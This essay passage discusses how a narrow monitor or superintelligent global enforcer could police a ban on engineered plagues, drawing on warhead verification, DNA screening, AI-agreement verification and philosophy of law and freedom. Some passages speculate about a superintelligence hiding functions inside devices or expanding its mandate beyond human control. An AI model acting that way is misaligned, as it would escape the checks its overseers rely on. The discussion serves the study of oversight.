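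Three periods can't prove a general theory, and rival states have many other reasons to distrust agreements. But the tradeoff suggests that an agreement is easier to reach when the monitor catches more violations for each secret it reveals, and that accuracy alone is the wrong goal. A camera in every military base would be very accurate, but no government would accept it.

For biologists, the equivalent secrets might be an unpublished discovery or a company's new vaccine. Biologists could not opt out of a global enforcer's oversight the way a state can withdraw from a treaty, so the enforcer might have little reason to leave their secrets alone unless its designers required it to.

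### A warhead test that reveals only a match

A future treaty might require countries to dismantle individual warheads. Inspectors would need to know that each warhead was real, but its design is a closely guarded secret. One solution is to measure the warhead with a device that shows only a green or red light. The host country would have to trust that the device didn't store or leak its measurements, and the inspectors would have to trust that the host hadn't rigged the light.

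Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), propose a test that never records the secret. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With illustrative numbers, it works like this:

1. Both sides accept one warhead as a genuine reference. Inspectors might choose it at random from deployed missiles, where a country is unlikely to keep fakes.
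2. The host secretly prepares two sets of detectors. These contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics. The host knows how many neutrons will pass through each part of a real warhead, and adds enough bubbles beforehand to bring every detector to an agreed total of 5,000. If a part lets 3,000 neutrons register, the host adds 2,000 bubbles. Behind a denser part that lets only 500 register, it adds 4,500.
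3. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item they are testing.
4. The two sides send the same number of neutrons through each object, and the inspectors count the bubbles.

If the item matches the reference, every detector shows about 5,000, whatever the design. The count varies randomly by about 70 either way, and the host adds its bubbles with matching random variation, so the noise reveals nothing about the design either. If a fake lets 3,400 neutrons register where a real warhead lets 3,000, that detector shows about 5,400, far more than chance would explain.

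The host could try to hide the fake by adding only 1,600 bubbles to that detector. But half of the time the inspectors would put the rigged set behind the genuine reference, and the detector would show about 4,600. A host that tried this in ten separate tests would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of never being caught. It would also risk giving away its secrets, because readings other than 5,000 contain information about the objects, while an honest host reveals only that the two objects match.

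Glaser and colleagues tested the idea with computer simulations. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues showed in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that real detectors could distinguish arrangements of metal cubes without revealing the arrangements. Nobody has yet used the method to verify warheads under a treaty. Even a perfect version could check only the items presented for inspection, so it couldn't find a warhead that the host had hidden in a cave.

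### Tripwires and structured transparency

The warhead test is an extreme case of a narrow monitor. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, describes a more general approach called structured transparency, which lets people learn what they need from information without exposing the rest. Such an arrangement has to protect the data that goes in and limit what others can infer from the result. It must also let people check that both the data and the result are genuine, and control who may change these terms. A bomb-sniffing dog at an airport does part of this job, since it can pick out a suspicious bag without anyone seeing inside the others.

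A similar monitor already exists in biology. SecureDNA, a free screening service, checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. Cryptography scrambles both the order and the list before the comparison, so the service doesn't learn what harmless DNA a customer wants and the customer doesn't see the list. A virologist could order thousands of harmless fragments without revealing her project, but legitimate research on a listed virus would still produce a match, so she might need a permit in advance.

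Laboratories can do a lot of work without ordering new DNA, so a monitor for biological weapons might have to look in many other places. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann point out in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that nuclear weapons activity is relatively large and easy to observe, sometimes even from space, whereas a biological weapon might come from a few people in a small laboratory. They think preventing such attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. To avoid the usual abuses, they propose a network of automated monitors that would reveal nothing to any human unless it detected something that met preset criteria, which they call tripwires.

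These monitors would collect far more than the bubble detectors do, so what they reveal would stay narrow only as long as their software kept the rest secret. Peterson and colleagues describe an American precedent called ThinThread, a system that William Binney started at the National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause to link the target to serious crime. The government cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later used a similar system without those protections. Both systems could collect the data, and they differed only because of a policy decision.

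Peterson and colleagues therefore want open designs that anyone can inspect, monitors that watch one another, and deployment by all sides at the same time. They admit they have no simple answer to the risk of one state finishing its part of the system first. That state might attack before the others were ready, and fear of this could lead the others to strike early.

### Verifying agreements about AI

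Researchers have recently applied these ideas to possible agreements between countries to limit AI development. Such an agreement could require developers to test a powerful model before releasing it, or limit how much computing power they use to train one. The biggest AI projects need thousands of specialised chips, which are relatively easy to count. But the chips also process trade secrets, military plans and private conversations, so countries would not want foreign inspectors to read everything on them.

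In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues set out six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Using several overlapping methods would make it harder to cheat by defeating just one. Baker and colleagues say that important technical problems remain and the system would need safeguards against abuse of power.

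A monitor could, for example, record sealed digital fingerprints of the work done in a data centre. The developer would later declare what the chips had done, and a secure machine trusted by both sides would repeat a random sample of that work. If the results matched the fingerprints, inspectors would learn that the declaration was accurate for those samples without seeing the model. This resembles the warhead test, because the inspectors' random choice makes lying risky. It has the same limit, since it doesn't cover chips that the developer never declared.

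Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), assume that countries don't trust one another and have the resources to attack the monitoring equipment. The same assumption is sensible for anyone designing a global enforcer, because people may not trust the enforcer and it will certainly not trust everyone it polices.

### What narrow monitors need

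A narrow monitor can enforce only a precise rule. The bubble detectors can establish whether two objects match, and SecureDNA can check whether an order resembles something on its list. Neither could enforce a ban on "contributing to biological weapons", because whether a scientist had broken it might depend on her intentions. To judge those, an enforcer would want to see her messages and purchases and know who her friends are. Vague wording therefore widens the caution margin around a rule and also gives the enforcer a reason to watch more of people's lives.

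Any rule precise enough for a simple device to check will leave out some dangerous conduct, as the test ban shows. A list of dangerous sequences may also have to stay secret, and biologists who can't see it can't tell whether someone has added a harmless vaccine strain. They would need reviewers they trust to read it for them.

Both sides also have to trust the device. Biologists would want to know that a monitor in their laboratory wasn't sending their results elsewhere, and the enforcer would want to know that the biologists hadn't tampered with it. One method from arms control is to build several identical devices and let each side take apart a random selection, so that nobody can prepare a special copy for inspection. This works best when the device is simple, because a superintelligence might be able to hide a function in a complicated one that no human expert would find, however many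 copies they examined. A crude detector full of droplets could therefore be a better safeguard for the biologists than a much more capable machine, because they could understand everything it did.

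## Legal and philosophical arguments about perfect enforcement

Some lawyers and philosophers would object to a monitor for biologists even if the biologists understood it completely and it never made a mistake. Many of them think people need some room to break rules. Others think people are less free under an authority that could interfere with them at will, even if it never does. Most of these writers have ordinary laws in mind, such as speed limits and copyright, so their arguments may not apply to an enforcer that forbids only one act.

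### Punishing every violation or making violation impossible

Critics of perfect enforcement often fail to distinguish two ways of achieving it. A camera can catch every driver who runs a red light, or a device in the car can apply the brakes whenever the light is red. Rich calls the braking device an "impossibility structure" in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*. The camera gives drivers a strong reason to stop but still lets them run the light and pay the fine, while the braking device removes that choice.

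Prevention has some clear advantages over punishment. Nobody goes to prison for a crime they couldn't commit, and the police have less reason to stop innocent people. At American sobriety checkpoints, officers typically arrest about one driver in every hundred they stop. If cars wouldn't start for drunk drivers, the police could leave the other 99 alone.

Rich also notices that people can go right up to the legal line if they know a device will stop them from crossing it. A virologist whose DNA synthesis machine refused to make the weapon's genes could order anything else she liked without first learning what the mandate forbids. Her caution margin would disappear, as long as nobody held a refused order against her. Once people rely on such a device, a failed attempt no longer shows criminal intent, but an enforcer that still kept a file on everyone whose orders were refused would bring the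 margin back.

Reliable prevention would also weaken the case for harsh penalties. Accuracy alone would not lower the penalty for building the weapon, but if nobody could build it, there would be nothing left to deter. No device is that reliable, though, and Rich expects the people who get around it to be the most determined offenders, so the enforcer would still need penalties for them.

A mistaken block usually does less harm than a mistaken conviction, but it can be harder to contest. A person wrongly accused of a crime gets a trial, but someone whose order a machine wrongly refuses may get no hearing. People may also resent prevention that is good for them. In the 1970s, the US government briefly required new cars to have a lock that prevented people from driving without a seat belt. The public protested, and Congress banned the requirement.

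### Breaking laws in order to change them

Custers (2023) argues in *The right to break the law?* that legal systems need violations to develop. When people break a rule and officials respond leniently, lawmakers may learn that the rule has become unfair. For example, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. Custers compares this to evolution, in which mutations supply the variation that lets a species adapt. Most mutations are harmful, and he accepts that most violations are too.

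The people who suffer most under an unjust law may have little say in the legislature. This weakens the reply that a legislature can change a law without anyone breaking it. Custers gives the example of South Africa under apartheid, where the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules themselves. In such places, people often had to break the law to have their objections heard.

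Much of this disobedience works even if the state punishes all of it. The US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in 1967 because Mildred and Richard Loving had broken it and challenged their convictions. Opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards in public, and breaking the law was part of the message. If the Lovings had been physically unable to marry, they would have had no convictions to challenge. This part of Custers's argument therefore counts mainly against prevention. Strict punishment may even help get rid of bad laws, as President Ulysses Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address, because it makes the public notice them.

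But certain punishment would prevent reforms that depend on people quietly breaking the law. In a 2013 essay, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike asked how Americans could have decided to legalise marijuana if nobody had ever used it. Same-sex couples likewise lived together for decades in places where the law forbade their relationships, and their neighbours came to see that they did no harm. People who change minds this way need to go unpunished for years, and few of them want to become a test case.

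In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain worried that lawmakers had written many laws on the assumption that enforcement would be patchy. If technology makes enforcement complete, the same laws have a much harsher effect. Many devices stay connected to their makers after sale, so a court can order the maker to change them. In 2006, a Texas court ordered the satellite television company EchoStar to switch off the recording function in machines already in customers' homes because the machines infringed a patent belonging to its rival TiVo, though an appeal court put the order on hold. With older, unconnected machines, EchoStar would have paid damages and the customers would have kept their recorders.

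This is a good reason to rewrite old laws before enforcing them perfectly, but a much weaker argument against a new mandate whose drafters know the enforcer will catch every violation.

### A right to violate the law

German constitutional judges have objected to mass surveillance partly because it may deter people from lawful behaviour and partly because it covers so many people who have done nothing suspicious. Both objections weaken as AI gets better at singling out violators. Rademacher (2020), in *Of New Technologies and Old Laws*, therefore looks for a limit that would still apply to a very accurate system, and considers a "right to violate the law". If he is right about the older objections, accuracy does shrink the shadow that enforcement casts over lawful behaviour, and opponents of perfect enforcement have to argue that imperfect enforcement is valuable in itself.

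Custers calls a right to break the law an oxymoron. Rules would have little point if people could choose which ones to obey. He would instead give police officers and judges the freedom not to enforce a rule, as long as they explain why. Software could record their decisions so that similar cases received similar treatment.

But the right makes more sense as a limit on the state's methods. People have no right to hide stolen goods at home, yet in many countries the police need a judge's permission to search for them. This rule helps some guilty people, and most citizens accept that because it also protects their own privacy. A right to violate the law could work in the same way. The state could still punish the violations it discovered, but for most laws it could not use technology that discovers or prevents every violation.

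Some people already want a limit like this. Supporters of a ban on traffic cameras in Iowa argued that drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with speeding, and baseball players chose to let some of their umpires' mistakes stand. People don't generally make the same argument about murder, and Rich observes that much of society wants the gravest crimes prevented or punished almost regardless of what that takes.

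Leaving the choice to officials, as Custers prefers, has a drawback when the official is a superintelligence. Discretion allows officers to forgive a frightened driver, but also to favor their friends and punish everyone else. In a police force with thousands of officers, individual biases may partly offset one another, and courts can correct them. A single global enforcer would have one policy on mercy, and it might never apply that policy to its critics.

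### Emergencies and judgement

A driver may need to break the speed limit to get an injured passenger to hospital, and a ship's captain may need to enter a forbidden port in a storm. According to Rich, in most such cases prosecutors decline to press charges or the court accepts a defence of necessity. These protections help only if people can break the rule. In a car that can't exceed the limit, the passenger may die. Engineers could add an emergency override, but people would misuse it.

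A superintelligent enforcer might not face this dilemma, because it could tell a real emergency from a false one. If the law excuses the driver, enforcing it accurately means letting the car speed up. The objection therefore applies mainly to simple devices, including the narrow monitors that are easiest to trust. A DNA synthesis machine that can only compare an order with a list can't determine whether a laboratory needs a forbidden sequence to test a vaccine during an outbreak, so someone would have to be able to grant permission quickly.

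Günther's deeper objection would hold even if the enforcer had better judgement. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, so people have to work out for themselves what a general rule requires and then find the motivation to follow it. They can also demand reasons for the rule, and others can hold them responsible for breaking it. Günther thinks this practice of giving and demanding reasons distinguishes a law from a computer program. If machines do the judging, or make the right action automatic, people may lose the habit of moral reasoning, and with it the ability to criticise the rules they live under.

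Günther's claim about lost habits is a prediction, and he doesn't measure how large the loss would be. He also accepts that the loss is a matter of degree, and says it would be hard to argue publicly against a device that stops drunk people driving. People who can't drive home drunk still have to decide whether to keep their promises, look after their parents and tell the truth. An enforcer that sent each person an individual directive for every situation would leave them far fewer such decisions.

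Günther adds that if AI regulates the use of AI, the regulating AI needs regulation too, and so on without end. A global enforcer has this problem from the start, because somebody has to judge whether it has followed its mandate. If only another machine is clever enough to judge, people have to trust that machine instead.

### Doing right when wrong is impossible

Laws set out what people ought to do, whereas a locked door or a speed limiter only restricts what they can do. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) worries that if technology replaces too much of the law, people will stop being moral agents. He borrows philosopher Shannon Vallor's example of an imagined Athens whose citizens hardly notice the laws that smoothly steer them. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they can't explain why their actions are good or what a good life would be.

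Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, asks whether a loss of agency could be measured. He imagines replacing the law of contracts, accidents, trusts and land with technology. Contracts would execute automatically, self-driving cars would never crash, and electronic fences would keep people off one another's property. People would have fewer occasions to act on their own decisions. To show that agency can be counted, Lucy adapts a method that the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter devised for measuring freedom. A person who can walk down a street, take a glass of juice from someone's premises and walk away has one more opportunity for agency than a person whom an electronic fence stops from taking the juice.

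People might use the time saved on contracts and driving to do something more rewarding. Lucy accepts that this could make up for the loss, but doubts that it will, because the companies building the technology have shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. He also considers whether the machines' own agency could replace what people lose. He grants that machines may be agents in a thin sense, but regards them as tools, whose value depends on their use to others.

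Both arguments depend on how much the technology takes over. In Lucy's thought experiment, it replaces most of private law, while a perfectly enforced ban on one weapon would prevent only one kind of act, which almost nobody wants to commit. Under such a ban, a biologist would still have to decide whether to share her data, credit her students and admit her mistakes.

The biologist could even deserve credit for not building the weapon. In a 1969 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man whose brain can be secretly controlled by someone who will intervene only if the man is about to make the wrong choice. The man makes the right choice by himself, so the controller does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible for his choice although he couldn't have chosen differently. An enforcer that steps in only at the last moment is in the controller's position. Almost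 every biologist would refrain from mass murder for her own reasons, and the enforcer would play no part in her decision.

Brownsword considers keeping the most serious crimes under ordinary rules, so that people can develop morally by choosing to obey them. This suggestion fits badly with a short mandate. For mass killing, it would mean risking millions of lives so that the few people tempted to kill could choose not to. But Brownsword also says that regulators must above all protect the conditions that human life depends on, along with the conditions for making plans and moral choices. A plague would destroy all of these for its victims, while a ban that removed the means to make one would leave everyone, including potential attackers, with nearly every other moral choice.

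### What slack is worth under a short mandate

Leaving room to break a ban on engineered plagues seems to have no benefit. Nobody needs to release a plague to show that the ban is unjust, and no society is likely to discover that its ban was too strict. Custers himself says that societies should decide which rules require unconditional compliance and which should never be perfectly enforced.

In other areas of law, slack in enforcement may be very valuable. Under a law against insulting the government, it lets people complain to their friends and discover that others agree. It is less valuable in tax law, because other people have to make up the missing money, but it spares a teenager from filing paperwork for an evening's babysitting and lets people live with complicated rules until somebody simplifies them.

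The case for perfect enforcement therefore depends on the enforcer's mandate staying narrow. An enforcer would struggle to keep a promise to ignore everything else it saw, and people would keep finding other serious crimes for it to stop. Rich expects the same pressure to expand what individual devices do. A speed limiter needs only the car's speed and the local limit, but it could easily include a tracker, and governments and companies would want the data.

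It would be better to make the enforcer very good at detecting the banned weapon and poor at detecting everything else than to leave slack in the weapons ban. Some people might want that slack in case the enforcer's mandate is later expanded, since an enforcer that can't reliably find a hidden laboratory probably can't find every dissident either. But the slack would also let some laboratories go undetected. If the enforcer's only instruments were inside DNA synthesis machines, a new ban on insulting the government would be almost impossible to enforce at first. People would see the new instruments arriving and have time to object. A general surveillance system gives no such warning, because the enforcer only has to change what it looks for.

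The drafters could also get the single rule wrong, as with the definition that covers a live vaccine. Laws often need correcting. Dutch lawmakers amend the average law every five years, according to research that Custers cites. Under a perfect enforcer, nobody could make the vaccine illegally and show that it works, so the evidence would have to come from somewhere else. A sealed laboratory could have permission to make forbidden strains for testing, or an independent panel could review every refused order and recommend changes to the definition.

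The panel would also help with another of Rich's worries. Trials are public, so people can see what a law does and protest if it seems unjust, but with prevention they may not know that the state has taken an option away. By publishing a summary of refused orders, the panel would make the mandate's effects visible, although it would have to leave out details that could help someone make a weapon or steal a discovery.

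### Acting before a crime

An enforcer that predicts well might know that someone will commit a crime before the person has done anything. Philosophers call punishing the person in advance "prepunishment" and have debated whether it would be fair. In *Time and Punishment* (1992), Christopher New described a man who is certain to break the speed limit tomorrow on a road so remote that nobody could catch him afterwards. A policeman who knows this fines him today. The man pays, and the next day he speeds. New argued that if the policeman really knows, it is hard to say what is wrong with collecting the fine early. He thought we object mainly because in real life we are almost never sure that someone will commit a crime.

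Saul Smilansky replied in *The Time to Punish* (1994) that the man is still innocent when he pays, and that respecting him as a person means leaving him the chance to change his mind, even if everyone is confident that he won't. In *Determinism and Prepunishment* (2007), Smilansky argued that this answer is harder to give for people who believe that we are responsible for our actions even though earlier causes settle them. If the crime is already settled, they need some other reason to wait. He presented this as a problem for their view and did not recommend prepunishment. They could answer that people deserve punishment only for what they have done, just as nobody earns a medal for a rescue she will carry out next year.

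New's example works only because the policeman lets the crime happen. An enforcer that can stop a plague will stop it, so no one will deserve punishment for a plague. If it also punished the would-be attacker for the plague, it would be punishing him for something no one did. It could still punish him for what he had already done, such as growing the virus or recruiting helpers, as existing laws on attempts and conspiracy do.

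Blocking someone requires much less justification than punishing him. A passer-by may grab the arm of a man who is about to push someone under a train, whether the man is wicked, confused or sleepwalking. The passer-by is protecting the victim and makes no claim about what the man deserves. Blocking also takes nothing from the man except the chance to act, so if the passer-by was mistaken, an apology may be enough.

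Locking people up because of a prediction is harder to defend. The prisoner loses almost as much as a convicted criminal does, even if the state calls it prevention. And when dangerous people are very rare, even an excellent predictor flags many harmless people. The enforcer would have good reason to watch flagged people more closely or refuse them certain materials, but no right to treat them as murderers.

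Smilansky's point about changing one's mind supports waiting as long as is safe before intervening. Detaining an attacker a year early takes away chances to give up that he would keep if the enforcer blocked the attack at the last moment. With a plague, the last safe moment might come well before the release, because a laboratory accident could be just as deadly.

### Whether people are free under an enforcer that rarely acts

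Suppose the enforcer publishes a one-line mandate, makes no mistakes and steps in about once a century. Whether the people living under it are free depends on what freedom is, which philosophers dispute.

Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), held that people are free when nobody can impose an arbitrary will on them. Laws don't make them unfree if the laws are general, apply to everyone and are known in advance, because people can then plan around them as they would a river or a mountain. The enforcer does very well by this standard, and its accuracy helps, because an official who makes mistakes is harder to plan around. It would do badly if it kept its definition of the weapon secret or changed the definition without notice.

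Hayek's standard is less useful for judging how much the rules forbid. In a 1961 critique, Ronald Hamowy pointed out that if people know gangsters will attack them in a certain neighbourhood and can stay out of it, Hayek's reasoning seems to imply that the gangsters never coerce them. A clear and permanent ban on all virology would likewise be general and known in advance, but it would force every virologist to find another career.

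Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), look at how many options other people leave open. The formula that Carter takes from Steiner, as Lucy explains it, is roughly:

freedom = actions available ÷ (actions available + actions that other people prevent)

Freedom depends on which combinations of actions are available, as well as which single actions. Suppose a virologist can choose whether to build a weapon this year and whether to go abroad next year, which gives her four combinations. If the enforcer imprisons everyone who builds the weapon, she can no longer build it and then go abroad, but she keeps the other three combinations. If the enforcer makes the weapon impossible to build, she keeps only two. By this count, prevention takes away more freedom than certain punishment does.

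Carter and Kramer also take probabilities into account. If the enforcer imprisons every weapon-maker but also one innocent biologist in ten, the virologist has only a 90% chance of being able to obey the law and then go abroad. Her total falls from 3 to 2.9, and perfect accuracy would bring it back to 3. In real life she has an enormous number of options, so losing those that involve building a plague would barely change her total. The people the plague would have killed keep all their options, so the world is almost certainly freer with the enforcer than without it.

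Some philosophers think that counting options misses what matters about freedom. Charles Taylor pointed out in 1979 that a dictatorship that bans religion but has few traffic lights might forbid fewer individual acts than a democracy with many. Few people would call that dictatorship freer. This objection has little force against the one-line mandate, because building a plague is not an important part of anybody's life. It becomes serious if the mandate expands to forbid a few rare but important acts, such as founding a political party.

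Philip Pettit would be much less satisfied with the enforcer. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a person is unfree if someone else has the unchecked power to interfere with her, whether or not they use it. His standard example is a slave whose kind master may let him do anything he likes, but who still needs the master's permission. Accuracy alone makes no difference to this kind of unfreedom, because an enforcer that never misjudged anyone could still expand its mandate, and people could do nothing about it. A more capable enforcer would have even more power over them.

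Pettit argues that a state can tax and police its citizens without dominating them if they share control over it and can contest its decisions. People under the enforcer would be free in his sense if they could change its mandate, challenge a refusal before someone independent and shut it down. They would also be fairly safe from a device that could only refuse to make one set of genes, because its power would be so small. On Pettit's account, such a device is therefore better than a wise and gentle superintelligence with unlimited power.

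Kramer objected with the example of a giant who is strong enough to enslave his neighbours but wants only to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant's strength takes almost nothing from their freedom if there is almost no chance that he will ever bother them. Kramer and Carter can still explain what is usually wrong with having a master. A slave who has to flatter his master can't both speak his mind and keep his comforts, so he has fewer of the combinations of options that they count. Pettit replied that if freedom depended on how likely interference was, a slave could make himself freer by charming his master, which seems wrong because he would still be a slave who depends on his master's good mood.

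With a superintelligent enforcer, much of this disagreement depends on how sure people can be of its future behaviour. Kramer's neighbours know the giant well, but nobody has long experience of a superintelligence, and a small chance that it will turn against everyone would weigh heavily in Kramer's count as well. If people could somehow prove that it would never exceed its mandate, Kramer would call them free. Pettit could agree if the proof rested on controls that people had built and could maintain, but not if it rested only on the enforcer's good character.

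Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody can meet Pettit's standard. Citizens can restrain a government only if enough of them can act together, but a group strong enough to do that is also strong enough to oppress any individual, so everyone is always at somebody's mercy. Pettit's defenders can answer that millions of strangers who might one day combine are less of a threat than a master who is ready to act now. An enforcer is much more like the master, since it is already organised and needs nobody's help.

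Simpson's objection still matters if the enforcer is put under human control. A committee that could give it orders would have the enforcer's power over everyone else. Letting several independent groups switch the enforcer off, without letting any of them direct it, would be safer. Even then, a group with access to the switch could threaten to leave the world undefended against the plague.
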